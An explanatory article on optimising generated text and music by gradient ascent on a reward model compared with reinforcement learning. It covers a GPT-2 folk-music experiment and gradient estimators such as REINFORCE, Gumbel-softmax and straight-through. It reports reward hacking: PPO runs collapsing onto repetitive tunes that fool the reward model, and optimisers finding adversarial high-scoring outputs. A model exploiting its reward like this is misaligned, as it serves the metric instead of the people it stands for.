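# Optimising generated text and music by gradient ascent on a reward model, compared with reinforcement learning

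## Two ways to use a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that predicts, as a single number, how much people will like a piece of text or music. Developers use reward models to improve generators, the networks that write the text or music. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the generator produces samples, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator so that it produces high-scoring samples more often. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) attributes this procedure's fame to the release of ChatGPT.

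Reinforcement learning uses only the reward model's scores. But the reward model is differentiable, as neural networks generally are, so backpropagation, which applies the chain rule through a network layer by layer, can also compute how the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This gradient could be used to raise the score by editing the text directly or by adjusting the generator. Whether this method can replace reinforcement learning depends a good deal on how language models represent text.

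### Tokens, embeddings and logits

A language model works with tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 entries. In the sentence "The band played a hornpipe", each common word is one token, while "hornpipe" is too rare to have its own entry and is split into several tokens.

Music works the same way once it is written as text. Folk musicians share tunes in ABC notation, where a letter stands for a pitch, a number after it for the length of the note, and a vertical stroke for a bar line. In the line `A2A2|c2A2|`, the first bar is the A above middle C played twice, and the second is the C above that followed by the same A. Gwern Branwen's essay *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* prints tunes like this as GPT-2 token numbers. The first bar becomes 32, 17, 32, 17, where 32 is the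 token for "A" and 17 is the token for "2".

The token numbers are only labels, so the model first turns each one into a vector. The one-hot vector for "A" has 50,257 entries, all 0 except for a 1 in the position for "A". Multiplying it by the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, selects the row for "A", which is the token's embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers. The matrix therefore defines 50,257 points in a 768-dimensional space, and almost none of the points in that space are token embeddings.

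At its output the model produces one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose that after `A2A` only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2 for "2", 1 for the bar line and 0 for "G". The probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A program then draws one token at random in these proportions, appends it to the line and runs the model again on the longer line. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step, which *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper on language-model training, writes as

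$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the generator's weights and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before position $i$.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

The method used for large language models goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers had found in early experiments that people could not score continuations of a passage consistently on an absolute scale, so they asked people to pick the best of four instead.

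Most later work uses pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, connects a choice between two outputs to a hidden score for each. If output $a$ has score $r_a$ and output $b$ has score $r_b$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two tunes have scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 listeners in 100 would choose the first tune. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the listener's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the listener chose the first tune and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other harder than it would have pushed them apart in the first. As Lambert points out, only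 differences between scores matter, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. Instead of 50,257 logits, a small linear layer produces one number from the model's internal state at the final token. Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from the same pretrained network as their generator, reasoning that it had to understand language.

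Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model on 5,000 human comparisons for style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. The labels were noisy. On four-way choices in two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. At first, people compare only text from the original generator, so their comparisons don't constrain the reward model's scores for very different text. To address this, the researchers in some runs collected new comparisons as the generator changed and retrained the reward model on them.

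### The objective and the reinforcement learning loop

A generator trained for reward alone can drift into exactly that uncharted territory. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the generator from before the training began:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

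The first term is the average score of the generator's samples. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's probability distribution is from the reference model's, times a constant $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. For a single sample the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. If a tune is 20 times as probable under the trained generator as under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1, its reward falls by 0.3.

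Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the output varied and keeps the generator near the text on which the reward model is valid. It also helped define the goal in their style tasks, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers turn the penalty off entirely.

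The loop that maximises this objective has three steps. The generator samples outputs for a batch of prompts; the reward model scores each finished output; and the algorithm changes the weights to make the better outputs more probable and the worse ones less so. The update rests on a short piece of calculus. Leave the penalty aside and write the average score as a sum over all possible outputs, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

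$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

and one can estimate it by averaging over samples. This is the policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the generator. The reward enters as a plain number, and the formula would be the same if a person, a stopwatch or a coin had supplied it. That is why the term "black box" fits.

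*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of faulty rewards, lists policy-gradient methods as the usual way to optimise a language model against a reward of this kind. Three names come up constantly:

- REINFORCE, the basic form, applies the formula as it stands, usually after subtracting a baseline such as the average score, so that a sample counts as good only if it beats the average.
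- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) takes several steps on each batch, cuts off the incentive once a token's probability has moved a set fraction in the favoured direction, and uses an extra network, the value function, to estimate a separate baseline for every token.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps PPO's cut-off but drops the extra network, and compares each sample with the mean score of a group drawn for the same prompt, in units of the group's standard deviation.

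If GRPO samples four tunes for one prompt and they score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the update makes the tune that scored 3 more probable and the tune that scored 1 less probable. The two that scored 2 contribute nothing. Because each tune gets a single score, every token in the best tune gets equal credit, including any wrong notes. Only averaging over a great many samples can separate the good notes from the bad. Ziegler and colleagues trained each generator on 2 million sampled outputs.

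### Following the gradient to the input

After running PPO on folk music, Branwen thought this approach wasteful. In reinforcement learning, the "environment" is whatever provides the reward, often a game or a physical system that can't be differentiated. Here the environment is a neural network, which Branwen writes "can be queried, differentiated, and optimized over like any other." Ordinary training holds a network's inputs fixed and uses backpropagation to adjust the weights. Branwen proposed holding the reward model's weights fixed instead and using backpropagation to adjust the input until the score goes up.

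The reward gradient is the derivative of the score with respect to the input. For a tune of 100 tokens in the smallest GPT-2, it consists of 76,800 numbers, 768 for each position, and one backward pass computes them all. Multiplying them by the embedding matrix estimates how the score would respond to each token in the vocabulary at each position, which gives about five million estimates for the tune. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) contrasts this gradient, which covers all the candidate tokens, with GRPO's update, which works through the log-probability of the one token the generator sampled. The estimates are linear extrapolations that hold only for very small changes to the input, so they can be inaccurate when one note replaces another.

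There are two quite different things to do with a reward gradient.

One can change a single sequence while all weights stay fixed. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) does this for reasoning problems. It starts from the logits of one answer and adjusts them by repeated gradient steps to lower the loss

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) - \lambda\, r(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. The first term does roughly the job of the KL penalty, since it favours answers that the language model finds probable. The result is one better answer, if all goes well, and the next question needs the whole optimisation again.

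The other way is to change the generator's weights, $\theta$. The gradient then has to pass from the score back through the generated tokens and the logits to $\theta$. This takes more computation during training, but afterwards the generator produces improved outputs with no extra computation. The training also has to work across the whole range of prompts, and errors in the gradient affect the weights, whereas someone optimising single sequences can discard a bad result.

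Branwen planned to combine the first approach with ordinary training by improving a whole collection of tunes through gradient ascent and then, if a fast generator was still needed, training one to imitate the improved tunes. This doesn't require passing the reward model's gradient back to the generator.

### Where the chain breaks

For one token in a generated sequence, the path from the score back to the weights has three links:

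$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial e} \cdot \frac{\partial e}{\partial \ell} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding that enters the reward model and $\ell$ is the vector of logits from which its token is sampled. Backpropagation can handle the outer links, but not the middle one, because sampling a token is not differentiable.

The three candidates after `A2A` have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To draw one, a program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "2" if the number is below 0.67. If the number is 0.5, slightly lowering the logit of "2", so that its probability falls to 0.66, does not change the choice, and the embedding that enters the reward model stays the same. Only when the probability passes 0.5 does the embedding jump to that of the bar line. The derivative of the embedding with respect to the logit is therefore zero everywhere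 except at the jump, where it does not exist. By the chain rule, the gradient for the generator is also zero. In autoregressive generation, the gradient is blocked in this way at every position, and each drawn token also changes the logits of all the later ones.

The policy gradient avoids this problem because it differentiates the probability of the token, not the draw itself. To use the reward gradient, one has to replace the draw with something smooth. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), which works with models that fill in masked tokens over several passes, describes one substitute, a soft token that is fed to the reward model and is the average of all the embeddings weighted by their probabilities. Other methods, such as Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator, approximate a real draw more closely. In its simplest form, the substitution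 also requires the generator and the reward model to share a vocabulary. Reinforcement learning does not require this, because one can always convert the finished text into the reward model's own tokens.

Someone who changes a single sequence can avoid drawing tokens by adjusting the embeddings directly, but the resulting vectors must still be turned back into tokens. For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "A" at (1, 0) and "c" at (2, 1), and the reward gradient at "A" were (0.5, −0.2). A step of size 0.1 from "A" would lead to (1.05, −0.02). The reward model can score that vector, probably a little higher than "A", but the vector matches no token, so it can't be printed as a note.

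Attempts to climb the reward gradient run into three obstacles again and again:

- **Non-differentiable sampling:** the draw of a token passes no useful derivative back to the logits, so every method needs an approximation, and the approximation may point the wrong way.
- **Adversarial inputs:** an optimiser can find outputs that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, an extreme case of the reward over-optimisation that also troubles reinforcement learning.
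- **Off-manifold outputs:** the optimised vectors may resemble no real text or music, so that the score is unreliable and the nearest real tokens may make no sense.

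## A case report: GPT-2, folk music and a proposal to drop the agent

Branwen, an independent writer who had been generating poetry and music with GPT-2, came to this proposal through a failed project. From November 2019 to January 2020, he tried to use the code of Ziegler and colleagues, which OpenAI had released in September 2019, to generate better folk tunes. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the attempt.

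A model trained to predict the next token tends to wander or get stuck repeating itself, because its training doesn't evaluate the tune as a whole. Branwen expected a reward model, which scores the whole tune, to catch at least the repetition. He tried poetry first but gave up after a few rounds, because poems took too long to rate and each had different flaws, often ones that only knowledge of the world could fix.

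### Forty hours of listening

The generator was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which Branwen had already trained to imitate ABC notation. He reports in *GPT-2 Folk Music* that the first version, trained on 48,064 tunes, kept inserting stray spaces that made its output unplayable. Hundreds of ratings against such tunes did not fix the problem. Shawn Presser, a collaborator, suspected that the cause was GPT-2's tokeniser, which expects spaces where English has them. ABC doesn't need spaces, so Branwen deleted them from the training tunes and retrained the model, and the errors stopped. He then trained a larger version on 205,304 distinct tunes.

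The music task was harder than the original ones. Ziegler and colleagues trained their generator to continue a given passage for 24 tokens. Branwen wanted whole tunes of up to 256 tokens, starting from only the `X:` that begins every ABC file. He also had two consumer graphics cards in place of OpenAI's eight data-centre cards, and cut the number of samples per PPO update from 512 to 18. All else being equal, that makes each estimate of the policy gradient about five times as noisy. The code also still had a rule from the English tasks that gave a fixed score of −1 to any output without a full stop in the expected place. ABC rarely uses full stops, so practically every tune scored −1 until Branwen found the rule and removed it.

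Branwen was the only rater. A script played him about ten seconds of each of two tunes, and he pressed a key for the better one or for a tie. He could do about 200 ratings an hour before he needed a break, and he collected 7,429 in more than 40 hours. He made fewer judgements than that, because he entered each tie as two ratings, one win for each tune.

Tunes that would not convert to audio, or that matched a handwritten list of repetitive patterns, lost automatically. These automatic results brought the dataset to 25,508 ratings, of which Branwen made less than a third by ear. He later worried that the reward model had learned to spot broken notation and little about music. His published script also has a bug. When both tunes are broken, an earlier test catches the pair before the rule for ties can apply, so the second tune always wins. Since the order was random, this added noise to the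 labels but no consistent bias.

### Collapse onto one tune

In each round, Branwen retrained the reward model on all the ratings so far, ran PPO against it and rated tunes from the run. A round took a few hours at first, but later PPO alone could take a day or more. He completed about 23 rounds.

The runs that Branwen did not stop, and that did not crash, ended in collapse. The generator settled on a single repetitive pattern that the reward model scored highly but a listener would reject within seconds. In one such tune, titled "CreamPot", the bar `c/c/c/c/c/c/|`, six quick repeats of one note, recurs almost unchanged until the tokens run out. Branwen would rate the variants of the pattern as bad, retrain and start again. A day or two later the next run would collapse onto a different pattern, which gave him one more counter-example.

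Branwen had loosened the KL penalty early on, lowering its starting strength $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.02 and raising the target divergence from 6 to 25, because the original settings left the generator almost no freedom to change. They were probably too strict because the tunes were long. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an output, so a target of 6 allows less than a tenth as much divergence per token in a 256-token tune as in a 24-token continuation. When the collapses continued, he strengthened the penalty again. The runs then stayed stable for longer before collapsing suddenly.

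A penalty for diverging from the reference model did not prevent this. A generator that always writes the same tune $y$ has a divergence of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is small if the reference model gives that tune a high probability. Language models tend to give high probability to continuing a repetition once it has started. So a tune made of one repeated note may have been among the lowest-penalty ways to fool the reward model, though Branwen did not measure this.

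### Ninety-three wins in 210

For a final test, Branwen stopped a run after about 7,000 iterations, shortly before he expected it to collapse. He compared its tunes with those of an untuned model, listening to each for up to 20 seconds without knowing which was which. He preferred the tuned model in 93 of 210 comparisons, which is 44%, although he gives it as 46%.

If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 51%, so the test rules out a large improvement, as judged by Branwen, but doesn't establish that the tuning did harm. The models also differed in more than the tuning. The tuned model descended from the version trained on the larger collection of tunes, while the untuned one was the earlier version without spaces, and Branwen sampled from them with different settings.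 These differences may have shifted the result in either direction.

Branwen mainly blamed the reward model, which he thought had too few ratings to learn from. The results of Ziegler and colleagues partly support him. In a test with simulated labels, they needed 20,000 to 60,000 queries before a model nearly the same size as Branwen's did about as well as one trained directly on the true reward. But in their style tasks, 5,000 four-way choices were enough for people to prefer the tuned model at least 86% of the time, and 20,000 choices did no better. Those runs used a model with 774 million parameters and much shorter outputs.

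How the samples were paired for rating may matter as much. Ziegler and colleagues showed people different continuations of the same passage, while Branwen paired unrelated tunes. Two unrelated tunes differ in key, metre, melody and length, and a single rating doesn't show which difference mattered. Branwen likened shared openings to using identical twins in an experiment, which removes most of the irrelevant variation. He had avoided shared openings because they made the programming harder. He also regretted not searching systematically for better training settings, which would have taken little compute for the reward model, and wondered whether the learning rate had been wrong.

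Later work makes it unlikely that the problem was reinforcement learning in general. In 2020, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* applied the same basic method to models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, 11 and 57 times the size of Branwen's. People rated the larger model's summaries of news articles above human-written reference summaries of comparable length. Branwen took the result as support for his diagnosis, reasoning that larger models learn more from each rating.

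If the reward model could not distinguish good tunes from bad ones, replacing PPO with a more efficient optimiser, as Branwen proposed, would only have produced bad tunes sooner. The new optimiser would have improved the music only if it also helped to repair the reward model, which Branwen argued it would.

### The proposal, step by step

In reinforcement learning the generator is also called the agent. Branwen proposed to remove it from the optimisation altogether and to change how the reward model learns. The full cycle would run as follows:

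1. People compare pairs of tunes, with enough overlap between pairs to place all the tunes in one ranking.
2. A Bradley-Terry model converts the comparisons into a quality score for each tune.
3. The reward model learns by ordinary regression to predict that score from the tune.
4. Each tune, whether random or taken from the collection, becomes a sequence of embeddings, and gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the predicted score. The ascent stops after a set number of steps, or once the average score exceeds that of the previous collection.
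5. The improved tunes replace the old collection. People rate pairs of them, and the new ratings go back into step 2.
6. If someone needs a fast generator, a language model trains on the improved collection by plain imitation.

The ranking in steps 1 to 3 is meant to address the worry that a network trained on isolated pairs might never learn a general notion of quality. It might memorise some quirk that separates the two tunes in each pair, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such circular preferences are impossible in the code Branwen was using because, as the previous section explained, its reward model gives each output a single number. Regression doesn't remove the risk of memorisation, since a network can memorise scores too.

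Step 2 would also need a different way of collecting ratings. Branwen's script used each tune in only one comparison per batch, so a Bradley-Terry model had almost no information linking one pair to another. His remedy was a Bayesian version that starts from the reward model's prediction for each tune and updates it with the available comparisons. The uncertainty in the resulting scores could then help choose the next comparison. The program could take the tune with the best estimate, draw a plausible score for every other tune from its range of uncertainty, and present the rater with the best-estimate tune and the one with the highest draw. The rater would then spend more time on tunes that might be the best. This method doesn't depend on gradient ascent, so a PPO run could use the same scores.

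The proposal departs from reinforcement learning at step 4, and Branwen left much of that step open. He didn't specify how large the gradient steps should be, how to turn the final vectors back into notes, or how to keep a tune musical while its score rose. His objective contains only the reward. He did point to PPLM, a 2019 method from Uber that also follows the gradient of a language model to keep the text sensible.

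### Why it might work

Branwen started from the idea that ignoring the reward gradient was wasteful, and he hoped that using it would make the days of PPO training unnecessary. But the gradient is computed from the reward model's score, including its errors. If the model wrongly gives a higher score to a repeated note, the gradient points towards more repetition.

He also liked the idea of revising a tune as a whole. A generator writes from left to right and can't revise the opening after writing the ending, whereas gradient ascent can adjust every position at every step. Branwen imagined doing the same with fiction. An author would change a character's name from Miriam to Mary in one passage and hold that passage fixed, and gradient ascent on the text's probability would carry the change through the rest of the book. But a name is a discrete choice repeated in many places. Changing only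 one "Miriam" to "Mary" may lower the text's probability even if changing all of them would raise it, so small steps could easily stall between the two versions.

The argument most relevant to Branwen's failed runs is that gradient ascent could supply more varied counter-examples. Once PPO finds one way to exploit the reward model, nothing pushes it to find another, so each long run gave him essentially one bad tune to rate. With gradient ascent he could start from, say, 11 random sequences and optimise each separately. Even if all 11 ended in nonsense, they would probably expose several different faults in the reward model, which he could correct in a single round of rating. That expectation is reasonable, but different starting points don't guarantee different faults. If the reward model favoured repeated notes strongly enough, all 11 sequences might have ended in repeated notes.

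Finally, the optional imitation step would spare users the wait for gradient ascent. It relies on next-token prediction, which is stable and had worked well for Branwen from the start. He compared the step to expert iteration, in which a slow search finds good answers and a fast network learns to produce them directly. Imitation would work just as well with tunes from another source, such as the best of many samples, so its value to this proposal depends on whether gradient ascent finds better tunes with the same amount of computation.

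### An untested idea

Branwen himself named the most likely drawback, which is that the optimised embeddings might not convert back into a sensible sequence of symbols. He noted that attempts to optimise the inputs of BERT and T5, two other language models, had this problem. It would also undercut his argument about counter-examples, because a rater can't listen to a vector that corresponds to no note. If the nearest real notes make a dull tune with an ordinary score, rating that tune teaches the reward model nothing about the fault that the optimiser found.

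He never ran the procedure on his tunes, so the experiment shows only how PPO failed for one person with a small model and a weak reward model. In later additions to the essay, he proposed a different and much simpler method, in which a language model trains on lists of options sorted from best to worst and then generates new lists, starting with the best option. His 2023 plan for another attempt at poetry began with training on a small set of good poems and did not include gradient ascent.

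The idea came up again in September 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, in a discussion of OpenAI's summarisation work. The discussion opened with the question of how much of OpenAI's success came from learning what people prefer and how much from optimising a generator to satisfy those preferences. Branwen urged people to use gradient ascent directly on the reward model. Another commenter replied that the idea had occasionally come up at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but that apparently nobody had pursued it. The commenter asked whether Branwen knew of any examples that used human feedback, and he did not. A third participant said that one of their own papers had done something similar.

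Reddy and colleagues' *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) had introduced at least a near-precedent outside text, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). A program optimises hypothetical sequences of behaviour, and people give feedback on them. As *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) describes it, a generative model produces the sequences to serve four objectives, and the accepted and rejected states become training examples for a set of reward models. This resembles Branwen's plan to optimise examples, have people judge them and retrain. One of ReQueST's test environments had a simple moving point, whose position can change by any small amount, unlike a note in ABC.

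The evidence for text came later. Branwen's essay now links to a small 2023 experiment that seemed to work, and Nel (2026) trained a language model by backpropagating a reward through a Gumbel-softmax approximation to its tokens. Both used the reward gradient to train a generator, which Branwen had wanted to drop.

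## How a gradient can pass through the choice of a token

The policy gradient starts from the average score over all possible outputs. For a single position that average is $\sum_i p_i r_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $r_i$ is the score of the text with that token in place. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\ell J = \sum_i r_i \nabla_\ell p_i.$$

Computing this sum directly takes too many runs of the reward model, because it needs the score of every possible token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that means 50,257 runs for one position and about 2.5 billion for two positions together. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) recommends computing it in full whenever that is feasible. For text it isn't, so researchers have developed four main ways to avoid computing the full sum.

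### A choice between two tokens

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show how differently these methods behave. Let the token $x$ be 0 or 1, let the generator choose 1 with probability $p = 0.2$, and let the reward be $(x - 0.45)^2$. This function is a test problem from *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017), though the aim there was to minimise it and here it is to maximise it.

The reward is 0.2025 for token 0 and 0.3025 for token 1, a difference of 0.1. A single logit $\ell$ sets the probability of choosing token 1, $p = \sigma(\ell)$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\ell$ is $p(1-p) = 0.16$. The true gradient of the expected reward is therefore $0.1 \times 0.16 = +0.016$, and a generator that follows it will learn to choose token 1.

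The formula also gives a reward for $x = 0.3$, although no text contains three tenths of a token. Neural reward models likewise score vectors that match no token. Three of the four methods depend on how the reward behaves at or around such in-between points.

### The score-function estimator

The policy gradient of the earlier sections is the oldest of the four. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the name REINFORCE and proved that its average equals the true gradient. For one drawn token $x$ with reward $r$, the estimate is

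$$\hat g = (r - b)\, \nabla_\ell \log p(x),$$

where $b$ is the baseline. When the choice is between 0 and 1, $\nabla_\ell \log p(x)$ is simply $x - p$.

With $b = 0$, a draw of token 1 gives $0.3025 \times 0.8 = +0.242$, and a draw of token 0 gives $0.2025 \times (-0.2) = -0.0405$. Their probability-weighted average is $+0.016$, the exact gradient. But four draws in five have the wrong sign, and the standard deviation is 0.113, seven times the gradient. Reducing the standard error to half the gradient takes about 200 draws.

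Now let $b$ be the mean reward, 0.2225. Token 1 gives $0.08 \times 0.8 = +0.064$ and token 0 gives $(-0.02) \times (-0.2) = +0.004$. The average is still $+0.016$, but the standard deviation falls to 0.024, so nine draws give about the same precision as 200 did before. The baseline doesn't change the average as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the token drawn, because $x - p$ averages zero.

Williams had no theoretical basis for preferring one baseline over another. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) gives the formula for the baseline with the least noise, which weights each reward by $(x-p)^2$. In the example this baseline is 0.2825, and both draws then give exactly $+0.016$, so there is no noise. Computing it requires the rewards of both tokens, and anyone who has both could compute the true gradient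 directly. With a large vocabulary, a practical baseline can only approximate the least noisy one.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Another approach separates the randomness of the draw from the logits. It adds to each logit an independent random number $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, where $u_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and picks the token with the largest total. This noise has a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. Once the noise is fixed, the choice depends only on the logits.

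That dependence still jumps from one winner to another. In 2016 two groups independently proposed replacing "pick the largest" with a softmax. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, wrote the result as

$$y_i = \frac{e^{(\ell_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j + g_j)/\tau}},$$

and Maddison and colleagues called it the Concrete distribution, short for a continuous relaxation of a discrete one. The output $y$ is a soft token, a set of weights that sum to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close it comes to a one-hot vector. Because every step is now smooth, backpropagation can carry the reward gradient through $y$ to the logits, which makes this a pathwise gradient.

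Suppose the noise in the example is 1.4 for token 1 and −0.5 for token 0. The logits are −1.386 and 0, so the totals are 0.014 and −0.5, and token 1 is chosen. At a temperature of 1, the soft token is $x = 0.63$ and its reward is about 0.03, far below that of either real token. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft token is $x = 0.994$ and its reward is 0.296, close to the real token 1's reward of 0.3025.

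Averaging over all possible noise gives these results for the gradient, whose true value is $+0.016$:

| Temperature | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.023 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | −0.019 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | +0.007 | 0.23 |

At the two higher temperatures the estimate has the wrong sign, and averaging more samples would not correct it. The estimate turns positive below a temperature of about 0.17 and approaches the true value as the temperature nears zero, but by then it is noisier than the score-function estimator without a baseline. A low temperature makes the softmax nearly as abrupt as the draw it replaced, so most samples have almost no gradient and a few have a very large one.

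Both 2016 papers describe this trade-off. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training, stopping above zero. Tucker and colleagues tested the relaxed estimate on their version of the toy problem, where the best generator always chooses the same token. Because of its bias, the estimate settled on a random mixture of the two tokens, while all the unbiased estimators they tried found the right answer. Lowering the temperature was enough to get an acceptable solution. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) reports that, in a simulation with many successive steps, a temperature of 1 kept the estimates close together, but their average drifted further from the true gradient as the steps went on.

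The relaxation has nevertheless worked well in practice. In one test, Jang and colleagues trained networks containing layers of 20 random ten-way choices to fill in the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The test loss was lower with Gumbel-softmax (59.0) than with the score-function estimator (73.1), and a fixed temperature of 1 was sufficient. But the layers that received the soft choices were trained together with the layers that made them, so they could adapt to soft inputs. A reward model usually stays fixed while the generator trains, and it has learned only from real tokens. Its scores for soft tokens may be as misleading as the 0.03 above.

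*TaylorGAN* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also points out a mismatch on the generator's side. Relaxed training teaches the generator to produce good mixtures of tokens, but at test time it has to draw single tokens, and a good mixture may contain no good token.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator avoids giving the reward model soft tokens. It draws a real token, scores it, and then, when the gradient comes back, treats the draw as if it had been a smooth operation. Bengio and colleagues gave the method its name and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In the form now common for tokens, the estimate is

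$$\hat g = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\, \nabla_\ell p,$$

with the reward's slope taken at the token actually drawn. Programmers usually get this effect with one line of code, which feeds forward

$$x_{\text{hard}} + x_{\text{soft}} - \text{stopgrad}(x_{\text{soft}}).$$

The two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, so the reward model receives the real token. In the backward pass the software treats the stopgrad term as a constant, and the gradient flows through the remaining soft term.

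The slope of $(x - 0.45)^2$ is $2(x - 0.45)$, which is −0.9 at token 0 and +1.1 at token 1. Multiplying by $p(1-p) = 0.16$ gives −0.144 for a draw of token 0 and +0.176 for a draw of token 1. The average is

$$0.8 \times (-0.144) + 0.2 \times 0.176 = -0.08.$$

This average has the wrong sign and is five times too large in magnitude. It stays negative for every $p$ below 0.45, so a generator that starts at 0.2 and follows this gradient will end up always choosing token 0, the worse token. The method also gains no precision here, since the standard deviation is 0.128.

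The cause is the shape of the reward between the tokens. From token 0, the reward falls to a minimum at 0.45, then rises to a higher value at token 1. The slope at token 0 reflects only the initial fall, and swapping one token for another is too large a step to predict from that slope.

Suppose the reward is instead $0.2025 + 0.1x$, a straight line that gives both tokens the same reward as before. The score-function estimates don't change, but the straight-through estimate goes from an average of −0.08 to exactly $+0.016$ on every draw, because it depends on the reward for inputs that never occur in text.

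Bengio and colleagues noted that the estimator is biased, but wrote that for a single layer of random units "it has the right sign". The claim can't be true for every reward, because the two-token example has a single random unit and the estimator gets the wrong sign there. The claim is true if the reward keeps rising or keeps falling all the way from one token to the other.

Papers use "straight-through" to mean different things, which *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) criticises. Bengio and colleagues preferred a version that leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. In the example, this version averages −0.5. Jang and colleagues combined straight-through with their Gumbel-softmax method, using the winning token in the forward pass and the Gumbel-softmax weights in the backward pass. At a temperature of 1, this combination averages −0.05 in the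 example, which also has the wrong sign.

Straight-through gradients have nonetheless worked well in experiments. When Bengio and colleagues used random on-off units to decide which parts of a digit classifier to run, the straight-through version had the lowest test error of the seven designs they compared, at 1.39%, while the version trained with the score-function estimator had 1.89%. More recently, *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) reported that straight-through gradients optimised its simulations effectively despite their bias. Tucker and colleagues deliberately chose the valley as a bad case, and only experiments can show how often real reward models have such valleys between the tokens that matter.

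### Correcting the slope: ReinMax

For ten years after 2013, researchers mostly tuned straight-through methods by trial and error. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, then worked out what the plain version estimates when there are any number of tokens. They started by rewriting the true gradient in terms of differences between pairs of tokens:

$$\nabla_\ell J = \sum_i \sum_j p_j\,(r_i - r_j)\, \nabla_\ell p_i.$$

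This is valid because the probabilities always sum to 1, so subtracting the average reward from every $r_i$ changes nothing. They proved that the straight-through estimator, on average, computes the same sum with each difference $r_i - r_j$ replaced by a linear approximation from token $j$, which is the slope at $j$ times the step from $j$ to $i$. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) describes it as an unbiased estimator "of a first-order approximation of the true gradient". In the example, the approximation for moving from token 0 to token 1 is −0.9, while the real difference is +0.1.

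Liu and colleagues' own method, ReinMax, replaces the slope at $j$ with the average of the slopes at $i$ and $j$. This is Heun's method, a standard way of solving differential equations more accurately. In the example, the average slope is $(-0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1$, which equals the real difference, as it does for any quadratic reward. For more complicated rewards, it is only an approximation.

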